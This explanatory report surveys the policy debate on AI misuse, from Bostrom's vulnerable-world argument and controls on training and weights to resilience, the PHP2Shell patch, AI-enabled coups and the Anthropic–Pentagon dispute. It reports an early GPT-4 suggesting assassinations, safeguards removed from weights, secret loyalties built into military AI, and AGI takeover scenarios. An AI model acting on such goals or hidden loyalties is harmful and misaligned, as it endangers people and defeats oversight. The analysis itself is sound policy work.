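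Bostrom's general hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and people and governments have very varied motives. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

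Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those people with unusual motives who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. They might act from ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. Punishment does not deter them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide and a hundred times the rate in the table above. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and how many people actually try is an empirical question. He also expects the number to rise after a first attack, because it would give other people the idea.

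The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it would do. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might survive if the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if it is a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so groups with the motive and some resources have existed.

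Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, the number of potential attackers, would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. It might take thousands, hundreds or one. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one, a range of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, that range covers 10% of the possibilities when the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and 5% when it spans six.

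Bostrom sees more value in screening people when a technology is new. At first it may need special equipment and training, so only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening them could make a real difference for several years, until the technology became easy enough for anyone to use.

### Why an obedient AI makes this worse

AI could make weapons easier to use by supplying skills that a would-be attacker lacks, but only if it does what the attacker tells it. Much safety research is about alignment, which *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. The paper supports this research but warns of a "bad principal problem", a principal being someone on whose behalf another party acts. If the principal wants to do harm, a better-aligned system does more harm, with less risk of an accident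 that might have put the principal off.

The problem does not arise when the developer is honest and only a customer is malicious, because a model aligned with the developer refuses the customer. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, then trained it again to be less harmful. A tester with access between the two stages pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. It obeyed its user until further training made it put the developer's wishes first.

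Someone who holds the weights can reverse that further training and become the person whose instructions the model follows. In 2023 this cost hundreds of dollars and needed only consumer-grade computers. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend keeping malicious actors from getting the weights of powerful models or the large computing clusters needed to train them. They expect these measures to keep alignment research beneficial overall.

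*Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum, 2024, *Philosophy & Technology*) is more pessimistic. It responds to a proposal to make AI safer by building language agents, which store their goals and plans in ordinary sentences and so should be easier to instruct correctly and to understand. Auto-GPT, the software behind ChaosGPT, worked in much the same way. Yum argues that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions in general, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions. Harmful systems then become more likely, because armies, repressive governments and criminals have strong reasons to build them. Yum concludes that the harm will probably outweigh the good.

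The first two steps are hard to dispute, since a method for giving an AI any goal also works for bad goals. The last step does not follow from them, because whether the harm outweighs the good depends on how many people have bad goals, what they can do and how well others can stop them. Yum calls this part of the case speculative. But the argument does show that making AI easier to instruct doesn't limit who can instruct it. Yum adds that people who give dangerous instructions do not have to be evil, and might be mischievous teenagers or drunk.

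*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI that does not share its makers' goals might take control from humanity, and one that does what it is told could give its operators enough power to do the same. An unreliable AGI offers some protection from misuse, because a would-be dictator could not count on it. The paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, that some approaches could in principle avoid this, and that good governance is essential.

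In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because this seems easier to achieve than giving them good values, and partly because the people in charge like power. The first owner could try to stop everyone else from building one, but Herd thinks this would probably take sabotage followed by elaborate monitoring, with some risk of nuclear war, and that the owner might not dare. If the owner held back, AGIs that can improve themselves would spread to more and more owners, until one ordered an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which new players keep joining and the first to attack probably wins.

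One commenter on the essay saw a contradiction, because if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first AGI owner should have been able to stop the others. The reply was that such an act could succeed and still be very difficult. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. A third expected an obedient AGI to warn its owner if an order would end in disaster, which might restrain a rational ruler but not a member of the apocalyptic residual. After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, and hoped those governments would declare a moratorium on anyone else building one.

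### Watching everyone, or not building the model

People who accept the argument from numbers tend to look for measures that do not depend on refusing users one at a time. The first of two that Bostrom considers is preventive policing good enough to catch almost anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which every person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world economic output. The police would not need to know in advance who was dangerous, and the system could catch attackers who had used no AI.

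Bostrom's second measure is effective global governance, because some states would refuse to watch their citizens this closely. If a pathogen could kill billions, he considers even one such state unacceptable. Both measures would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so he raises the option of building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He does not recommend the Panopticon. He acknowledges that it could entrench a despotic government, and does not say whether the protection would be worth that danger.

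The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that controlling training is much easier than controlling use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. Inspectors can look for large clusters, but if a dangerous model already exists, they would also have to monitor every small cluster that could run it.

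Deleting the model would not solve this. The weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The institute has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition,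 and people could keep using existing models.

The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs 100 times the permitted computing power would therefore come within the limit in a little over four years at the slower rate, or about 13 months at the faster one. Research restrictions are much harder to enforce than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews and whistleblowers would help, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

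The institute's main fear is that AI itself will escape human control. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, but that a halt would help prevent those too. The halt would have to come before a dangerous model exists, because limits on training will not remove one that has already been built. Barnett's plan lets people keep using today's models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but it casts some doubt on that assumption.

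### Whether the argument counts against coordination

Most people who make the argument from numbers treat it as a reason for more coordination rather than as evidence that coordination is futile. Bostrom holds that some of these dangers could be contained only by institutions able to bind every state, though he leaves open whether such institutions would be worth their risks. Herd hopes for a global moratorium, and Barnett holds that restraint "must be global and internationally verifiable". Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere.

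In the formula, an agreement helps by reducing the number of people who can reach a dangerous capability. Suppose it cuts that number from a billion to 10 million. With no safeguards and no practical obstacles, the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one falls from 99.995% to about 10%. But if one developer outside the agreement publishes a comparable model, the number of people with access returns to a billion. An agreement that covers nine of ten developers may therefore give much less than nine-tenths of the protection, although it could still delay the danger while the tenth catches up.

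This reply shows that coordination would help if it were broad enough, but not that governments can achieve it. Many countries would have to agree, and any of them might refuse. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building between governments.

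## The case for making society harder to attack instead of restricting AI

Even if a few attackers will always get past the controls on AI, defenders can make their attacks less likely to work. A hospital, for example, can patch its software and keep offline copies of its records. Some experts would put most of the effort into this kind of resilience and restrict AI only to gain time.

In the formula for the chance of a catastrophe, resilience lowers the share of attackers who can carry out their plan. Suppose ten people a year give a model a catastrophic instruction, and half of those it helps could carry out the attack. Safeguards that block 90% of these instructions would cut the expected number of successful attacks from 5 a year to 0.5, and so would defences that foil 90% of the attacks. If somebody then publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the number stays at 0.5 with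 the defences but returns to 5 without them. Using both would give 0.05 before the release and 0.5 after it. These figures are invented, and they assume that somebody can build defences that good before attackers get the model.

### Why a fixed limit gets harder to enforce

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the case for restriction. She agrees that AI could soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success might kill thousands or millions. She rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the answer. She mainly criticizes the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to control chips, weights and safeguards, which she reads as an attempt to keep dangerous models away from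 terrorists indefinitely.

Her objection starts from a distinction between two possible targets for a limit. A frontier target covers the most capable models of the day, whatever they can do. These get more expensive to train every year, so few organisations can make them and a government can keep track of those few. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. Once one model has the ability, the cost of building another that has it falls steeply. Toner says the hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop with a good gaming chip in just a couple of years. Preventing terrorist misuse calls for a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world.

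She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on more and more people while catching a smaller share of the bomb-makers. She expects the same to happen with any attempt to enforce a fixed limit on AI.

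The argument is strong against controls on chips but weaker against a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. Few terrorists would train their own model even if training were cheap, so most depend on someone else to publish one. A publication ban could therefore stay effective for longer than chip controls, provided that every developer able to build such a model obeyed it. Cheaper training also makes universal compliance harder, because more developers have to obey the ban.

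### The adaptation buffer

Toner also criticises opponents of restriction who stop after showing that it would be draconian and ineffective, because the danger remains. She proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

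To prepare for cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, building the best models' abilities into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For pathogens, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

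Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and Toner supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, for example with trials that measure uplift. In 2025 Toner judged that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly in sight, so the buffer for that capability had begun. If it lasts the couple of years she mentions for other capabilities, it will end in about 2027.

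She does not promise the plan will work. If AI progresses very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and in that case she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

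*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) fits such measures into a more general scheme. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and how far it has spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls. The paper sorts adaptation measures by when they act. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones in case the criminal gets in (remedy).

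The table sets out their examples for an attack on infrastructure, and sorts the proposals for pathogens under the same headings.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders sooner; agree across borders to prosecute them | Screen DNA orders; track dangerous materials |
| Defend | AI-assisted security; networks for sharing warnings | Protective equipment; vaccines that cover many diseases |
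| Remedy | Spare capacity; rapid repair; compensation | Early detection of outbreaks; fast production of treatments |

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, not replace them. They favor it partly because it would make openness safer. A society that could cope with the misuse of a virology model would have less reason to keep the model from students and scientists.

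### One point of control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose restriction more strongly in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If one technical breakthrough made capable models cheap to train, the whole defence could fail at once, and the failure would do the most damage in a society that had relied on it and neglected other defences.

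They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects and not harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

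An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure and export controls on chips a modest one. Real nonproliferation would have to go much further, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. They expect it to require licences for releasing models and limits on what researchers may publish, and they ask its supporters to state where they would stop.

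Microsoft's identity checks have the first two marks, but Congress would have to vote for the checks. The American government's 30-day reviews of frontier models are less demanding as written, but the White House arranged them directly with the companies, so they come closer to having the third mark.

Like restrictions on AI, some resilience measures are precautionary and burden innocent people. A rule that DNA suppliers must screen every order burdens thousands of biologists who have done nothing wrong, and hospitals that replace old computers pay to prevent harm that others threaten to do. Kapoor and Narayanan can still reasonably argue that these burdens are lighter than those of a licensing regime for AI, and that the measures also protect against attacks that involve no AI.

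Resilience also needs coordination. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected it because it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and many local bodies to act on warnings, none of which the United States government does well. It is much easier to give orders to a few AI companies. Toner sees an advantage in the large number of people involved, because a state government or a start-up can do something useful without waiting for a treaty. Partial resilience therefore has some value from the start, but nobody is responsible for completing it.

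Industry has commercial reasons to oppose restriction. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models, so all four stood to lose from early limits. They may still be right, and Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan reach a partly similar conclusion without those interests. But a company that opposes restriction without helping to pay for the defences does only half of what Toner asks.

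### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 defenders faced PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind, later treat it as valid, and corrupt its own memory.

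A PHP developer had spotted this flaw in 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that nobody found a practical way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. One proposed fix would have broken older software, another would have let attackers knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons. Work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation now calls "a structural failure".

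AI changed the priorities. OpenAI was paying for audits of widely used free software, and the security firm Calif examined PHP with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August 2026, and its working attack showed that they mattered. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Google team found them independently some weeks later with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation prepared a fix and secretly sent it to large hosting companies and software distributors so they could protect most users before attackers learned of the problem.

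The flaws stayed secret until the final two days. On 20 October their reference numbers appeared on social media, and Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack. The foundation also accuses a distributor, Chainguard, of publishing software that contained the fix, which attackers could then study. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Chainguard did not respond when asked. The plan was vulnerable to what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, because any one of the firms that held the fix could end the secrecy for all of them. The foundation released the patches on 21 October, a day early, while European and British cyber agencies were advising organisations to take systems offline. Hundreds of websites went offline that day.

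The wave of break-ins that many expected did not come. Around 26 October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of attacks on decoy servers but none of a breach. Four days later, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the secrecy had "largely held" and had probably protected many servers.

Defenders moved much faster at some stages than at others. Calif's report and the patches were 71 days apart, well within the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to the British estimate. But the flaw had already gone about two years without a decision, and installing the patches could take longer still. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions so old that the project no longer repairs them. Researchers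 at the network company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. AI had sped up finding the flaws and proving they were dangerous, but people still had to agree on the repair and install it.

It is less clear that the defence prevented a disaster. Sanabria thought everyone had "lucked out", because the flaws were very hard to exploit and none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work. He also cited research suggesting that public programs are a poor guide to what criminals have in private. Amazon saw some exploitation before the patches came out, and Whittaker infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and describes "mass activity" soon after the release. A security company's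 decoys picked up much less. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists nine source addresses in the first 48 hours. That count covers only attempts on decoys, and a careful intruder on a real server may go unnoticed for months.

The episode is also an uncertain test of the adaptation buffer. OpenAI presented it as proof of a "Defender's Window", in which the best AI lets defenders find flaws first. That requires defenders to have something attackers lack. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI's programme gave free-software projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. Calif, however, said that it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more. If Calif is right, a criminal who opened an account and got past the safeguards could have used the same model in August. The defenders' advantage would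 then have been money, expertise and an early start, which are harder to count on than a lead of several months in AI.

On 23 November, after the repair, a further flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction. The lack of a disaster cannot settle this, because a good defence and a false alarm would both be expected to end without one.

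### Where defence is slow or expensive

PHP was in some ways an easy case, because one small team could write a fix that every website could copy for free. Even so, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. Reports of flaws are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, so better AI can add reports faster than people can deal with them. To avoid this, engineers in OpenAI's audit programme check findings before they reach a project's maintainers and help write the patches. The company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber tools for defenders with few resources. That should help them find weaknesses, but a water plant that cannot afford a security engineer still has nobody to fix them.

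Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and consider the companies' current programmes insufficient. They take some comfort from earlier automated tools, which for years have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download those tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. That advantage applies much more to a large software company than to a rural hospital. Partial protection may also move the harm instead of reducing it. If half of all hospitals improve their security and criminals have time for only a few attacks each, the criminals can pick their targets from the other half.

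Biology is harder to defend than software because new protections take much longer to develop and distribute. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months in 2020 to get from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A pathogen could spread around the world in much less time, so the best time to stop an attack is before the pathogen is released. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on each of these now. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to try to get past the checks with AI's help.

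Much of this is nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models. One advantage over chip controls is that attackers still need physical DNA, however good algorithms become. It shares a weakness with chip controls, since a single supplier that doesn't screen can serve every attacker who finds it. A success rate that is good enough for defending websites may also not be good enough for pathogens, where a single failure could kill millions. Some technologies may have no affordable defence, as in Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Toner treats AI misuse as a variation on dangers that societies have adapted to before, but her case is least certain for engineered pathogens.

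### Restrictions that only gain time

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when she presses them, want something temporary that she also supports, such as a delay of a year or two before anyone releases a new capability openly. She thinks some of them worry at least as much about AI taking over, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, which leaves listeners believing they want permanent surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time.

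They differ over how much time there is. Toner writes of a couple of years, and Kapoor and Narayanan of a few months at most. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, treats the attack on Hugging Face as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do in "upcoming months", though OpenAI sells tools to the defenders he is warning. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its oldest systems. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, the group will be exposed for a year. Delaying open releases by a year would close that gap, while a three-month delay would leave the group exposed for nine months.

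Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Toner about what to do if the defences are not ready in time. They would permanently keep the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills off the internet. Toner thinks that such a ban will eventually fail and that the effort of maintaining it should go into preparation instead. Her position is convincing for hacking, where defenders can repair many weaknesses and survive some failures. For pathogens, it seems reasonable to keep the ban for as long as it works while preparing for its failure. Even a temporary delay works only if nobody else releases a comparable model first, so those who only want to gain time still need rival developers to agree.

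## The case that those in control are themselves a danger

All these plans, even the ones that only gain time, give a few companies and governments more say over what everyone else may ask of an AI. Some critics think this creates another danger. The head of an AI company does not need a jailbreak, because the company can train a model that never refuses. A government can buy such a model or demand one. If the same people also decide who else may use the best AI, there may be nobody left who can resist them.

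The formula for the chance of a catastrophe shows why so few people could matter. Suppose 200 people could direct a frontier model without safeguards, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to seize power with it, and half the attempts would succeed. That gives 0.01 successes a year, the same number as in the earlier table for a billion ordinary users when a tenth got past the safeguards and a hundredth of those could carry out the plan. With these invented figures, even perfect safeguards for the public would leave half the total risk.

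### How a small group could seize power

Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and some have failed because too many refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could remove this check. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass the army's security tests and later turn on the army. Senior people could also keep exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could act openly.

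There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, and the first two routes depend on armies and ministries handing far more work to AI than they have so far. But some of the proposed remedies already conflict with nonproliferation. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share their best systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy from several suppliers, so that no single person controls everything. A single developer would be easier for inspectors to watch than five, but a plotter would need to capture only that one company.

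*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, so insiders will have each new capability before anyone else. Toner's adaptation buffer covers the same period. Lengthening it gives hospitals more time to prepare, but also gives insiders more time as the only users.

### Shutting people out

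Access controls can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The order followed a demonstration that users could jailbreak the company's models, according to the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

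The order had a security purpose, so it is not an example of repression, but it shows that one government could cut off users across the world within days and that those users had no say. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, complains that most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington also have no say. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from patching and other defences.

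Surveillance is a related worry. A provider that checks identities and keeps records can find a customer who repeatedly asks about pathogens, but the same records would show who had asked how to organise a protest or leak a document. A government that wanted a list of critics could use the existing system. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that a well-intentioned choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, since courts and legislatures sometimes prevent this. A dispute that began in late 2025 tested how well they do so.

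### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version named Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), safeguards on the commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes interrupt it, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

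The Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. The most powerful military in the world was restricted only by a contract and whatever refusals remained in the model, while ordinary customers were subject to filters and account reviews. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that controls are weakest for those who could do the most harm.

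In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but wanted assurances on the other two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

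Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters arrived on 4 March. That same day a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

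The Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* objected that Congress had meant the designation for companies beholden to the Chinese or Russian government. Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### The supplier as a security risk

Michael had set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile company, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition.

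Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in California on 27 August. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Nor can it patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI and relied on a lack of "trust" in the company. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

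On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas put more weight on training than on remote control. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about whether the contract covered an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

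The courts split partly because the laws are worded differently. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", which fits an uncooperative American supplier more easily. The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, while Katsas found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

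The argument from training is the stronger of the government's two. A developer that can train a model to refuse an order can also train it to favour someone, and Michael's fear of hidden biases is close to the fear of secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe. However, this argument applies to every supplier, and replacing Anthropic with a company that accepts all lawful uses does not make the technology easier to inspect. At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

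Joel Thayer of AFPI makes a democratic argument. He thinks a company may decline the government's business, but may not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and says its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have ended any veto.

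Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

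The dispute shows what can happen to a developer that tries to limit a government, but it is not a case of a dangerous instruction. Nothing in the court record shows that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans, and its stated demand was for lawful uses. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the Pentagon still had a supplier after Anthropic refused.

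### AI and targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. None of these accounts suggests that anyone told an AI to attack a school, so Minab belongs with accidents and recklessness rather than deliberate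 misuse.

The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. How much protection a human decision gives depends on how many people review the targets. One officer reviewing a thousand targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, which is far too little time to check them, but 100 officers working around the clock could spend over two hours on each. The public does not know which case is closer to the truth.

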